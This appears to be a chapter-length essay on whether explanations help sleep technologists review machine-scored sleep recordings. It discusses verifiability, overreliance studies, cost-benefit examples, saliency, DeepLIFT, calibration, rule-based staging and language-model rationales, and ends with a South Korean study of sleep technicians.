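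Fok and Weld's main example is software that reports whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If it reports that a path exists but gives no explanation, a person must either believe it or solve the maze, so the software saves them work only if they trust it without checking. If the software draws the path, the person can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is fast. The check can confirm that a path exists but can't rule it out, since a drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

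Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. All five results with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and three did with the AI's suggestions and confidence scores but no explanation. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. Only one of the 29 tasks, treating sepsis, was medical.

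The same kind of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. If software gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the favorable phrases, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, which may be harshly negative.

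Sleep recordings contain both situations. A highlighted spindle eleven seconds into an epoch is strong evidence for N2, because the AASM manual's criterion for N2 is a spindle or K-complex in the first half of the epoch or the second half of the one before. However, if slow waves fill at least a fifth of the epoch, the right label is N3, so the software could highlight a real spindle and still be wrong. Fok and Weld call such cases "plausible but wrong" and think they are a main reason why explanations rarely expose errors. The software can also label an epoch correctly as REM sleep but highlight a meaningless stretch of EEG. The reviewer may then reject a correct label, and at best has to score the epoch from scratch.

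On this account, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. If the model responded to something other than the spindle it highlighted, a technologist can still use the highlight as long as the spindle is real, but an engineer who relied on it to debug the model would be misled.

An explanation can save little time in sleep staging, because technologists already work out the stage quickly. A technologist who spends two hours on a night's recording takes about 7.5 seconds per epoch, including the time spent on events, and recognises a clear stage faster than that. An explanation could save more time on breathing events. To confirm a hypopnea, the reviewer has to judge how far airflow fell and for how long, then look for a drop in oxygen or an arousal on other channels. Software that showed those measurements beside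 the event would save the reviewer some of this work.

Fok and Weld distinguish problems with a demonstrable answer, such as a sum, from matters of judgement, a distinction they borrow from research on human groups. Scoring an equivocal epoch is a matter of judgement. When ten qualified scorers would split between N2 and N3, an explanation can show the reviewer why the epoch is hard, but it can't verify either label.

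### Why people skip a check they could make

Reviewers may not check an output even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance, the acceptance of wrong machine answers, as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right, and accept the machine's answer when the effort looks too great. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking noticeably easier.

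In five experiments, 731 crowdworkers had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. A path written out in words ("left, up, right") worked less well than a highlighted one, and no better than a suggestion with no explanation. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

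A clear sleep epoch is more like the small maze than the large one, so these results give little reason to expect much benefit from explaining every label. Errors were also easier to spot in the mazes than in a sleep recording. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path visibly went through a wall, whereas a wrong sleep label can come with evidence that looks entirely sound. The bonus result is relevant to how laboratories manage the work, because a technologist whose employer counts finished recordings and never audits the labels has little incentive to check carefully, whatever the screen shows.

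### What a perfect reader would gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from an ideal decision-maker who draws every possible inference from the available information at no cost. Let X be the recording, Y the software's label and Z the explanation, and let R be the best expected score the ideal decision-maker can reach with the information in brackets. The software computes Z from X and Y, so Z can't contain anything new:

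R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

If X includes everything the model used, the label is redundant too, so R(X, Y) = R(X) and the ideal reviewer would do just as well without the software.

Real reviewers tire, overlook things and don't know exactly how each pattern relates to the right label. The proof means that an explanation can help someone who has the whole recording only by making up for these limits. So it makes sense to find out first what reviewers miss without help. Guo and colleagues define the room for improvement as R(X) − R(A), where A stands for people's unaided decisions. If technologists already extract nearly all the useful information in the recording, no explanation will add much. The effect of a particular explanation is the change in real people's performance when they get it, which can be negative.

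A reanalysis of two earlier experiments compared how different explanations affected accuracy. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, on the sentiment of product reviews, no explanation changed accuracy by more than two percentage points.

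Guo and colleagues also dispute the verifiability argument. They point out that an explanation that verifies nothing can still help people make better use of what they already have, for example by indicating that the model is unreliable in this sort of case. This seems right for mandatory review. A warning on epoch 413 can show the technologist where to spend another ten seconds, even though it doesn't identify the correct label. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) supports the same approach to design, recommending that developers value a signal for the information it gives about the true state of affairs as well as about the AI's prediction, which is what ordinary feature attribution explains.

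### A worked example

Suppose the software has mislabelled 15% of the 960 epochs in a night, so 144 labels need changing. If the reviewer spends 5 seconds on each epoch, the review takes 80 minutes.

Suppose an explanation takes 2 seconds to read and raises the error detection rate by 10 percentage points, and the reviewer corrects every error they notice. If an explanation is shown on every epoch, the reviewer spends 32 more minutes and corrects about 14 more errors, or 2.2 minutes of reading per additional error.

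Now suppose the software shows the explanation only on the 192 epochs where its confidence is lowest, and that these contain half of the errors. The technologist still reviews all 960. The explanation adds 6.4 minutes to the review and helps the technologist catch about 7 more errors.

| Epochs with an explanation | Extra time | Wrong labels among them | Extra errors caught | Extra time per error |
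|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 960 | 32 min | 144 | 14.4 | 2.2 min |
| The 192 least certain | 6.4 min | 72 | 7.2 | 0.9 min |
| The other 768 | 25.6 min | 72 | 7.2 | 3.6 min |

The last row is the added review time of going from the selective display to the full one. A laboratory might accept it, but should first ask how else technologists could use those 25.6 minutes. If they caught just as many extra errors by looking at the raw signals for two more seconds, the explanation would have contributed nothing. Research on human-AI teams often leaves out this sort of burden. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) criticizes the usual definition of complementarity for this omission and proposes measures of efficient complementarity.

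The example also leaves something out, because an explanation can talk a reviewer into changing a label that was right. Let

- e be the share of labels that are wrong,
- Δd the rise in the error detection rate,
- Δf the rise in the share of correct labels that the reviewer wrongly changes,
- V the value of correcting a wrong label and H the harm of spoiling a correct one,
- Δt the extra time per epoch and c the cost of a unit of the reviewer's time.

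Showing the explanation is worthwhile if

e · Δd · V > (1 − e) · Δf · H + c · Δt

Correct labels far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small Δf matters a great deal. In the example, 816 labels are correct. If the explanation makes the technologist wrongly change one more of these in every hundred, that adds about 8 errors and leaves a net gain of 6 labels, at about 5 minutes per label gained. At 1.8 more per hundred, the new errors cancel the gain, even without counting the time spent. The selective display is safer because only 120 of the 192 uncertain labels are correct, so one more wrong change per hundred would add only about one error.

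Δf and Δt can also be negative. Highlighting a spindle that the technologist had overlooked might prevent them from changing a correct N2 label, and an explanation that saved one second per epoch would shorten the review by 16 minutes. But if the quicker review also lowered the detection rate by 5 percentage points, the technologist would miss 7 more errors.

V and H vary greatly between labels. An arousal that raises a patient's index from 14.9 to 15.1 can change the diagnosis, whereas moving one epoch from N2 to N3 usually changes nothing. The inequality therefore works better for groups of similar outputs than for a whole night's outputs together.

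The figure of 144 wrong labels is also too simple, because many experts would accept some of the 72 labels counted as errors among the uncertain epochs. How much this weakens the case for the selective display depends on how many of the uncertain labels are clearly wrong.

### Is proof of accuracy enough?

Other researchers think it is a mistake to ask for explanations of single outputs. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, think current techniques are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation, on the developers' own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), a policy article in *Science*, also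 opposes such a requirement, arguing that it overstates the benefits of explainability and undercounts the drawbacks.

Much in the history of medicine supports this position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Trials showed that these drugs worked, which was what patients needed. Plausible explanations have also done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, but a series of trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Human experts aren't very transparent either. A technologist can always give a reason for scoring an epoch as N2, but that reason may not be what decided the score. If a laboratory chose less accurate software because it was easier to interpret, some patients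 would get a wrong diagnosis that the more accurate software would have avoided.

The usual reply concerns responsibility. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023), the philosopher Sune Holm defends the Explanation View, that clinicians must have access to an explanation of why the software produced an output, against the Validation View, that proven safety and reliability are enough. A reviewer is responsible for a decision about one patient, and good average results across thousands of others may not justify it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) collects several similar arguments, including that clinicians who must justify their judgements need the means to do so. It also reports the counterargument that accuracy is all the justification a responsible user needs.

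The comparison with aspirin also has a weak point, because the drug will work the same way next year, but a manufacturer can update scoring software. The validation may then apply to a version that the laboratory no longer uses. Responsibility can also fall on people with little control over the tool. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* (2026) describes clinicians as a possible "liability sink" for software that they neither selected nor validated, though it also stresses that explainability cannot replace validation.

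Validation should determine whether a laboratory uses the software at all and how closely people need to check it. Explaining the label for a single epoch doesn't help with those decisions. But a reviewer can't tell from an accuracy figure which of tonight's labels are wrong, and needs reasons specific to this patient to judge that.

The technologist can find those grounds in the recording, so they need not come from the software. Pointing to a spindle justifies N2 just as well if the software gives no reasons. For sleep staging, then, the argument from responsibility supports access to the signals and enough time to read them more strongly than it supports explanations.

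The argument for explanation is stronger when the professional can't judge the evidence directly. A physician given a risk score computed from a hundred variables has no equivalent of the raw sleep recording to check it against. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) proposes that the demand for explanation should rise with risk, and would require clinically intelligible reasoning and an audit trail for each case in critical care, acute diagnosis and emergency triage. Routine sleep scoring doesn't obviously belong on that list. But a sleep physician who reads only the final report sees less of the evidence than the technologist does, and might reasonably want to know how many of the counted events were borderline.

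When software is more accurate than the person checking it and regulations require human judgement, Fok and Weld accept that explanations could help the pair match the software's accuracy, because explanations tend to make people trust it. In the AASM comparison, the weakest technician would have improved by agreeing with the software more often. But a reviewer who has learned to agree with everything won't catch the errors the review exists to find, and a laboratory that wants to match the software's accuracy would spend less by dropping the review.

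### Four jobs for an explanation

Whether an explanation is good depends on what the reviewer uses it for. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) says an explanation for clinicians should identify the supporting evidence, state uncertainty and limitations, and relate the result to the decision at hand. An explanation could help the reviewer of a sleep recording in four ways.

An explanation can show the reviewer where the evidence is. A mark on the EEG trace, for example, saves the technologist from searching for the spindle. The mark has to be on the signal itself, because a separate chart of channel scores would be another thing to search. But the mark also draws attention away from the rest of the epoch, which may contain evidence against the label.

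An explanation can test the label against a rule. For example, the software might report that slow waves fill 5.2 seconds of the epoch and that N3 requires 6. The technologist can then check the measurement and see how close the decision was. This kind of explanation comes nearest to the drawn path in the maze. But the measurement must use the manual's terms, which may have little to do with how a neural network reached its label. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* argues similarly that, for tests of memory and speech, a ranking of model features may be useful to developers, but clinicians need findings they recognise, such as reduced delayed recall.

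An explanation can signal doubt about an output. A confidence score of 0.55 gives no reasons, but it takes almost no time to read and suggests a second look. However, a high score on a wrong label can discourage the reviewer from taking the second look that would have caught the error. Another option is to show the two most likely stages. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received the AI's top two answers to questions from a range of tests. The suggestions helped when checking them took less effort than doubting one's own first answer, and sometimes served mainly to show people where to look. On some hard questions, the second suggestion was often right, but people may have discounted it because they had fixed on the first.

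An explanation can also support a record of the decision. The laboratory could store what the software proposed, what the technologist changed and the rule that justified the change. This would help a physician with a query or a patient who contests a diagnosis, but it wouldn't improve the check. If the software fills in the reasons automatically, the record could even make it look as if someone had carefully reviewed an epoch that nobody opened.

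These jobs can conflict. A display that presents the best evidence for N2 makes it harder to notice that the label should be N3. Fok and Weld mention an alternative in which the software gives evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. For a doubtful epoch, the software could mark the spindle and report the seconds of slow waves beside it. This display would take longer to read, so it makes most sense for a small share of the night's epochs.

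### What has to be measured

Neither this theory nor recent models of checking supply the values of Δd, Δf and Δt. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), which models how people check AI output and what they retain from it, relies on simulations rather than collected data. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that information can't have negative value for someone who uses it optimally, since they could always ignore it, but that real people may misread it or give it too much or too little weight. Only measurement can show how much weight a technologist gives to the seven-hundredth highlight of a night, and the maze experiments offer little guidance because each person did at most about thirty test mazes.

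*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (2026), an editorial, recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. It also recommends recording error detection, appropriate acceptance and rejection of advice, time and workload. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* would add a group that sees the explanation together with a measure of uncertainty. The hotel-review result suggests adding a group that sees random highlights, and the worked example suggests adding one that gets no explanation but two more seconds per epoch. Experiments with professional scorers have measured some review times, but a laboratory would also need to know how any saved time is used. Technologists might spend it on the difficult epochs, or their employer might give them another recording to score.

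## How explanations of a machine scoring are computed

Software can present an N2 label to the technologist with a coloured stretch of EEG, a similar epoch from another patient, a probability or a paragraph of text. It computes each of these differently, and the method limits what the technologist can conclude from it. In the earlier example, the software labelled epoch 412 N2 with a confidence of 0.62. The epoch's spindle occurs eleven seconds in, early enough to count towards N2 under the AASM manual.

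A neural network receives the epoch as a list of numbers, 18,000 if there are six channels and 100 samples a second. It combines them layer by layer into one score for each stage, and the stage with the highest score becomes the label. Many explanation methods start from the N2 score and work backwards to the samples.

### Saliency from gradients

The gradient of the N2 score at one sample is the rate at which the score would change if that sample's value changed slightly. Software can compute all 18,000 gradients in a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that developers use for training. It can then colour each sample of the trace by the size of its gradient to produce a saliency map. If small changes around second eleven would change the N2 score a lot, the map highlights the spindle there.

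But sensitivity to small changes is not the same as contribution. Consider a toy network that adds up the evidence for a spindle from a central EEG channel, c, and a frontal one, f, and stops at 1:

N2 score = min(1, c + f)

In epoch 412, c is 1.2 and f is 0.8. They add up to 2, so the score is 1 and would stay at 1 if either value changed a little. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the map is blank over the unmistakable spindle that produced the label, although it would highlight a faint one.

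### DeepLIFT and its reference

DeepLIFT avoids the problem by comparing the epoch with a reference input and dividing the difference in score among the inputs. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) used DeepLIFT to explain arousals to eight professional scorers.

With a flat signal as the reference, c, f and the score are all 0. From the reference to epoch 412, the evidence rises by 2 and the score by 1, so each unit of evidence adds 0.5 to the score. DeepLIFT therefore assigns 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 to the central channel and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the frontal channel. These shares always add up to the change in the score. In a real network, DeepLIFT repeats this division at every layer until it reaches the input samples.

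The answer depends on the reference. If the laboratory used an average epoch in which c is 0.6 and f is 0, the score would rise by only 0.4, and the shares would change.

| Method | Score at the reference | Central channel | Frontal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, flat signal | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DeepLIFT, average epoch | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The frontal channel now ranks above the central one, although the epoch and the network are the same. Both rankings are valid because each describes a different comparison, but a reviewer who doesn't know the reference can't tell what a ranking means.

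The display also shows only some of the attributions. The model in Kraft and colleagues' study scores how likely an arousal is to begin at each time step. They computed attributions only for the most probable onset, kept the ten channels with the largest totals, and drew a 60-second window around the onset. Within it they showed only positive attributions above a threshold. This simplifies the picture but removes the evidence against the event. A similar display for epoch 412 would mark the spindle and leave out any slow waves that had lowered the N2 score. For a global explanation, they summed the attributions over all the events in the test recordings chosen for the study and showed the 20 most important channels in a bar chart.

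### Heat maps built into the model

Class activation mapping requires a particular kind of network, whose last layer consists of several activation traces over time. The network averages each trace and adds up the averages with a weight for each stage. Without the averaging, the same sum gives a value for every moment:

map(t) = w₁ · A₁(t) + w₂ · A₂(t) + …

Here A₁(t) is the first activation trace and w₁ is its weight for N2. The map's average over the epoch equals the N2 score, apart from any constant, so the map shows exactly how the last layer computed that score, but not what in the signal produced the activations.

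*Automated sleep stage scoring employing a reasoning mechanism* applied this method to sleep stage scoring in 2022 and reached 86.9% accuracy. It also found that the design makes some scoring rules difficult to follow, though this had a limited effect on accuracy.

SleepXViT (Lee and colleagues, 2025) works on pictures of the traces, as a technologist does. It explains its scores using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the score backwards through the network, much as DeepLIFT does, to produce a heat map on the picture. For *SleepVLM*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained it and 13 other models on one set of recordings. On 53 held-out recordings from the same Montreal archive, it had the highest accuracy of all the models, with a κ of 0.771 and a macro-F1 of 79.3. On 100 patients from a Chinese hospital, κ fell to 0.694 and macro-F1 to 72.4. A technologist at that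 hospital would still have received a heat map with every label, but could not have told from the heat maps that the model was less accurate there.

### Waveform filters and similar cases

Many sleep networks begin with filters, short waveforms that slide along the signal. At each position, the network multiplies the filter by the signal point by point and adds up the products. The sum, called the filter's activation, is high where the signal resembles the filter. For example, a filter of (1, −1, 1, −1) has an activation of 8 on the signal values (2, −2, 2, −2) and 0 on a flat stretch of 2s. A half-second filter for spindles would have 50 values and oscillate about 13 times a second, and on epoch 412 its activation would peak around second eleven.

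Training often produces filters that resemble nothing in the scoring manual. Some designers therefore restrict the filters to Gabor kernels, which are waves that swell and fade, so the network learns only a frequency, a width and a few other settings for each one. A review interface can then show the filter beside the part of the EEG it matched, and at least one interface for sleep technicians does this. The picture shows that the network detected something like a spindle, but later layers may have given that activation little weight, so the spindle may not have determined the label.

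Software can also justify a label by showing similar cases. The simplest method stores the network's internal description of every training epoch, finds the epochs whose descriptions are closest to that of epoch 412, and shows them with the labels that human scorers gave them. These neighbours play no part in the network's decision, because the software looks them up afterwards.

During training, a prototype network learns a limited set of typical patterns, and it scores each new epoch by its similarity to them. If epoch 412 has a similarity of 0.9 to a spindle prototype whose weight for N2 is 2, the prototype adds 1.8 to the N2 score. Deng and colleagues describe one such network, WaveSleepNet, whose prototypes resemble the waveforms in the AASM manual. *Prototype-based sleep micro-structure learning for explainable and robust multimodal recognition* extends the idea to several kinds of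 signal and to sleep-related conditions.

Cases are attractive for review because a technologist can compare two epochs by eye in a few seconds. But the network measures similarity using its own internal features. It may match two epochs because both have a noisy electrode, while the technologist assumes it matched them because both contain a spindle.

### Confidence and how to test it

A network usually turns its stage scores into confidence scores with the softmax formula:

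confidence in N2 = exp(N2 score) / sum of exp(score) over all five stages

If the scores for epoch 412 are 2.2 for N2, 1.0 for N3, 0.6 for N1, −0.5 for R and −1.0 for W, the formula gives N2 a confidence of 0.62 and N3 a confidence of 0.19. The five values add up to 1, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the model is right.

To test calibration, developers run the model on recordings it has not trained on, group the labels by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct labels. Here is an invented night of 960 epochs in which 85% of the labels are right:

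| Confidence | Epochs | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.96 | 92% | 0.04 | 48 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 240 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.05 | 60 |
| Below 0.7 | 120 | 0.55 | 70% | 0.15 | 36 |

The expected calibration error is about 0.06. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of epochs in each group. A third of the wrong labels have a confidence above 0.9, even though the calibration error seems small and the average confidence over the night, 0.87, is close to the true accuracy. Perfect calibration would not remove all of these errors, because 600 labels with an average confidence of 0.96 should contain 24 errors.

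Developers can often improve calibration by dividing all the stage scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the formula. A temperature of 1.5 would lower the confidence for epoch 412 from 0.62 to 0.48 without changing its label. Developers choose the temperature using a separate set of recordings, so it may not suit a clinic with different patients or equipment.

Average confidence alone is weak evidence of calibration. *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) reports a classifier's mean confidence as 0.712 for N1, 0.899 for N2 and 0.916 for wakefulness. This order is sensible, since people also find N1 the hardest stage. But the N1 confidence is well calibrated only if about 71% of the classifier's N1 labels were right, and a model could rank the stages correctly and still be overconfident about all of them. It makes sense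 to test each stage separately, because N2 dominates the overall average and an error in N1 hardly affects it.

Calibration also depends on the reference labels. Suppose six of ten scorers would call epoch 412 N2. A confidence of 0.62 is close to the share who chose N2, but if the test uses only their majority label, N2 counts as correct. Developers should say whether they tested calibration against the split between scorers or the majority label. Confidence can also determine which epochs people review, as in a 2021 study listed in *Advancements, challenges, and prospects of explainable AI in sleep disordered breathing*.

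### Staging by written rules

All these methods try to recover reasons from a network that learned from labelled examples. *Staging by the Book* (Hardarson, Popov and colleagues, 2026) instead encodes the logic of the AASM manual in a computer program, so the steps that produce a label also explain it.

The program starts with facts about the whole night. For example, it determines whether the patient produces alpha rhythm, the 8–12 Hz waves of relaxed wakefulness, because the manual's rule for identifying when someone falls asleep depends on this. It also measures the patient's usual chin muscle tone, which it needs to recognise REM sleep.

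It then marks the features that appear in the rules. It uses YASA, an existing software library, to find spindles, rapid eye movements and slow waves. For alpha rhythm, the program moves a two-second window along the EEG in half-second steps and marks the window if at least half the signal's power lies between 8 and 12 Hz. It uses a similar heuristic for low-amplitude mixed-frequency EEG, the background of light sleep and REM sleep. It has no detector for K-complexes yet, although the N2 rule depends on them.

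With the features in place, the program tests each epoch against five rules and stops at the first one that fits:

1. N3, if slow waves fill at least 20% of the epoch.
2. W, if alpha rhythm, eye blinks or other signs of wakefulness fill more than half.
3. R, if there are rapid eye movements, low-amplitude mixed-frequency EEG and low chin tone, but no spindle or K-complex.
4. N2, if there is a spindle or a K-complex without an arousal in the first half of the epoch or the second half of the one before.
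5. N1, if the patient produces alpha rhythm, the previous epoch was W, and low-amplitude mixed-frequency EEG has replaced the alpha rhythm for at least half the epoch.

A second pass handles the epochs that fit none of these. It continues REM sleep or N2 from the previous epoch if nothing suggests a change. If that doesn't apply either, the epoch takes the previous epoch's stage.

Each test adds a log entry that gives the stage, whether the epoch met the criteria, and a sentence with the measurement. Hardarson and colleagues print the log for an epoch much like 412. Slow waves fill only 3.8% of the epoch, so it is not N3. It has no alpha rhythm or other sign of wakefulness. Only 22.6% of it meets the criteria for REM sleep. It has a spindle in its first half, and the second half of the previous epoch has four more, so it is N2. The technologist can read the log directly or ask questions in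 a chat window, where OpenAI's GPT-4 answers from the log and the program's source code. The same recording always produces the same labels and log, but the chat answers can vary.

### How accurate the rules are

Hardarson and colleagues tested the program on the 50 Sleep Revolution recordings, using the majority label of the ten scorers as the reference. The program agreed with the majority in 77.1% of epochs (κ 0.61) on the one recording they had used to tune it, but in only 60.5% (κ 0.42) on the other 49.

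| Majority label | Epochs | Program agreed | Program's most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 6,162 | 14.5% | N2 (43.4%) |
| N1 | 3,255 | 5.9% | N2 (54.7%) |
| N2 | 20,643 | 83.5% | R (12.1%) |
| N3 | 8,766 | 50.5% | N2 (24.5%) |
| R | 9,168 | 68.7% | N2 (28.9%) |

Estimates of total sleep time were off by 53 minutes on average, compared with 12 minutes for an individual human scorer. The paper gives no direct comparison with a deep network, but the gap is clearly large. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, which used other recordings, the 14 existing models had κ values from 0.63 to 0.77, and the average Sleep Revolution scorer matched the majority in 86% of epochs.

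Hardarson and colleagues mostly attribute the errors to the detected features rather than the rules. A reviewer with scoring experience examined 20 epochs, and whenever the reviewer rejected the program's label, the features behind it were wrong. The evidence is thin because only one person judged the epochs and all 20 came from the recording used for tuning. The failure on wakefulness may also be related to the second pass, since a waking epoch whose alpha rhythm the program misses can take the label of the preceding sleep.

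Given this accuracy, Hardarson and colleagues suggest running the program beside a deep network as a cross-check for auditing, debugging and governance, rather than as a replacement. An auditor could rerun it a year later and get the same log, and could trace any label to a rule and a measurement.

Using the program's disagreement with a network to flag wrong labels, though, would produce far too many false alarms. If the network is right on 85% of epochs and the program on 60.5%, the network must be right and the program wrong on at least 24.5%. In a 960-epoch night, that is at least 235 false alarms, while the network makes only 144 errors. The program's individual measurements look more useful. If the network labels an epoch N3 and the program finds slow waves in only 3.8% of it, the technologist can check the trace for slow waves.

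### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation needs separate tests for whether it is faithful to the model's computation and whether it is plausible, meaning that it looks right to a clinician.

A developer can test whether a highlight is faithful by replacing the highlighted part of the signal and running the model again. If the N2 score for epoch 412 drops sharply when ordinary background EEG replaces the spindle, but barely changes when the developer replaces a random second elsewhere, the network relied on the spindle. The replacement has to be realistic, since a flat line might change the score only because the training data contained none.

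Plausibility tests compare the explanation with what experts would point to. *Automated sleep stage scoring employing a reasoning mechanism* found that its heat maps overlapped with the characteristic waves that people use in manual scoring. Sleep is a good field for such tests, as *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers* points out, because clinicians already know which features separate the stages. But overlap doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the network, because a program that highlighted every spindle, whatever the network was doing, would also do well on N2.

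The log in *Staging by the Book* is faithful by design, but it often accompanies a wrong label. Across the 49 test recordings, the program labelled 13,598 epochs as REM sleep and listed the eliminated stages for each one, but the scorers' majority agreed with fewer than half of these labels. The reasons can also be wrong when the label is correct. Among the epochs where the reviewer accepted the program's label, the features, the rule and the type of decision were all correct in only 71%.

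### Rationales written by language models

Deng and colleagues' own system, SleepVLM, gives its explanations in prose. It is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. It receives pictures of three consecutive epochs and writes a rationale, the numbers of the AASM rules that apply, and a stage for the middle one. It was level with the best conventional networks, with a κ of 0.767 on the Montreal recordings and 0.743 on the Chinese ones. Only 5,006 of its training epochs, from five people, had full rationales. A larger model drafted these rationales, a technologist corrected each one, and a physician verified them.

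A sleep technologist rated the rationales for 1,530 test epochs from 0 to 5 on factual accuracy, completeness of evidence and logic. All the averages were above 4, but 11% of the rationales for the Chinese recordings scored 1 for factual accuracy, the grade for invented waveforms or descriptions that mostly contradict the picture.

In one published error, SleepVLM gave a convincing description of a spindle that did not exist. It labelled the epoch N2 instead of N1, the correct label, and described the spindle as a 12–14 Hz burst lasting 0.7 seconds in the central channel at 10 to 12 seconds. The rationale also cited a real K-complex, but this one came with an arousal and so did not count towards N2. In another example, which SleepVLM labelled correctly, the sentence about the spindle is almost identical except for the time. That spindle comes at 28 to 30 seconds, too late to count for its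 own epoch, so only the K-complex in the rationale supports the label.

A technologist could discover that the spindle was invented by checking the central channel at the stated time. But the rationale is about 130 words long and would take roughly half a minute to read, four times as long as a technologist spends on an average epoch.

SleepVLM writes its rationale before the stage, so the text could influence the label, but Deng and colleagues did not test whether it does. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested this for two medical vision-language models in radiology in *Position, Not Provenance*. They changed one clinical detail in the reasoning a model had written about an image, such as the side of the body or the presence of a finding, and checked whether the answer changed to match. For epoch 412, the equivalent test would be to remove the spindle from the text, leave the trace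 unchanged, and check whether the label changes from N2.

The result depended on how the edited text was returned to the model. When it was presented as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med's answers followed the edit in 33.3% of cases and MedGemma's in 55.9%. When it was inserted as though the model had just written it, the figures were 73.5% and 61.6%. Rewording the text without changing any clinical fact altered few answers, so the models used their stated reasoning in most cases. Edits that swapped left and right had the least effect.

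A high score on this test is only partly reassuring for a reviewer. If the label depends on the text, a spindle described in the text but absent from the recording can lead to a wrong N2 label, and the text would still accurately explain how the model reached it.

Other systems combine sleep recordings and language for different purposes. *EEG-VLM* (2025) predicts sleep stages from EEG images with language-guided reasoning, while *SleepLM* links over 100,000 hours of recordings to written descriptions. In *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification*, a language model judges whether an existing label is reliable and gives a reason. The word "consistent" appears in 91.5% of its reasons for accepting a label. The paper takes this as a sign of systematic assessment, but the count would be the same if the model were repeating a stock phrase. The paper acknowledges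 that experts still need to evaluate the reasoning.

### What tests without a reviewer can measure

Developers can run all of these tests offline, on stored recordings, before any technologist uses the software. Offline tests are an easy way to reject bad explanations, such as a heat map that leaves out the signals the network depends on, or a rationale that cites many spindles that are not in the recording. They can also show the most an explanation could achieve. In the invented night above, a warning on every label with a confidence below 0.7 would flag only 36 of the 144 errors, however carefully the reviewer worked.

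The published ratings of SleepVLM's rationales can't show how the explanations change the error detection rate, how many correct labels a reviewer changes to wrong ones, or how much time the explanations take. The technologist who rated the rationales was judging the text and saw the model's label with it, whereas someone reviewing a whole night has to judge the label and may not read the text. The ratings also pool right and wrong labels, so they don't show how persuasive the rationales are when the label is wrong, which is when persuasion does the most harm.

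Evaluating an explanation requires people who do the real task. According to counts cited by Kraft and colleagues, about 20% of evaluations of explainable AI include any user study, and about 5% observe real users at their own work.

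## What sleep technicians asked for, and the tool built from their answers

In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten sleep technicians in South Korea about what would help them if software scored a night's sleep and they only had to review it. The researchers built a tool from the answers and tested it with nine of the ten. The study is early and small, but it allows a comparison between what the technicians asked for and what they did once they had it.

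### Why the technicians deleted the labels

All ten technicians had a national licence and had scored sleep recordings before. Four had less than five years' experience (1.75 years on average), and the other six averaged 12.5 years. Eight had used autoscoring software but preferred not to consult it. They deleted its suggested labels and scored every epoch themselves. Doing this saves no scoring time, however accurate the software is.

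The technicians complained that the labels were inaccurate, and five of the ten named the lack of explanations as the main barrier to using AI. One said that because the tools gave no explanations, reviewing the labels meant scoring every epoch again. This is the problem Fok and Weld describe in theory, where checking an answer takes as much work as finding it.

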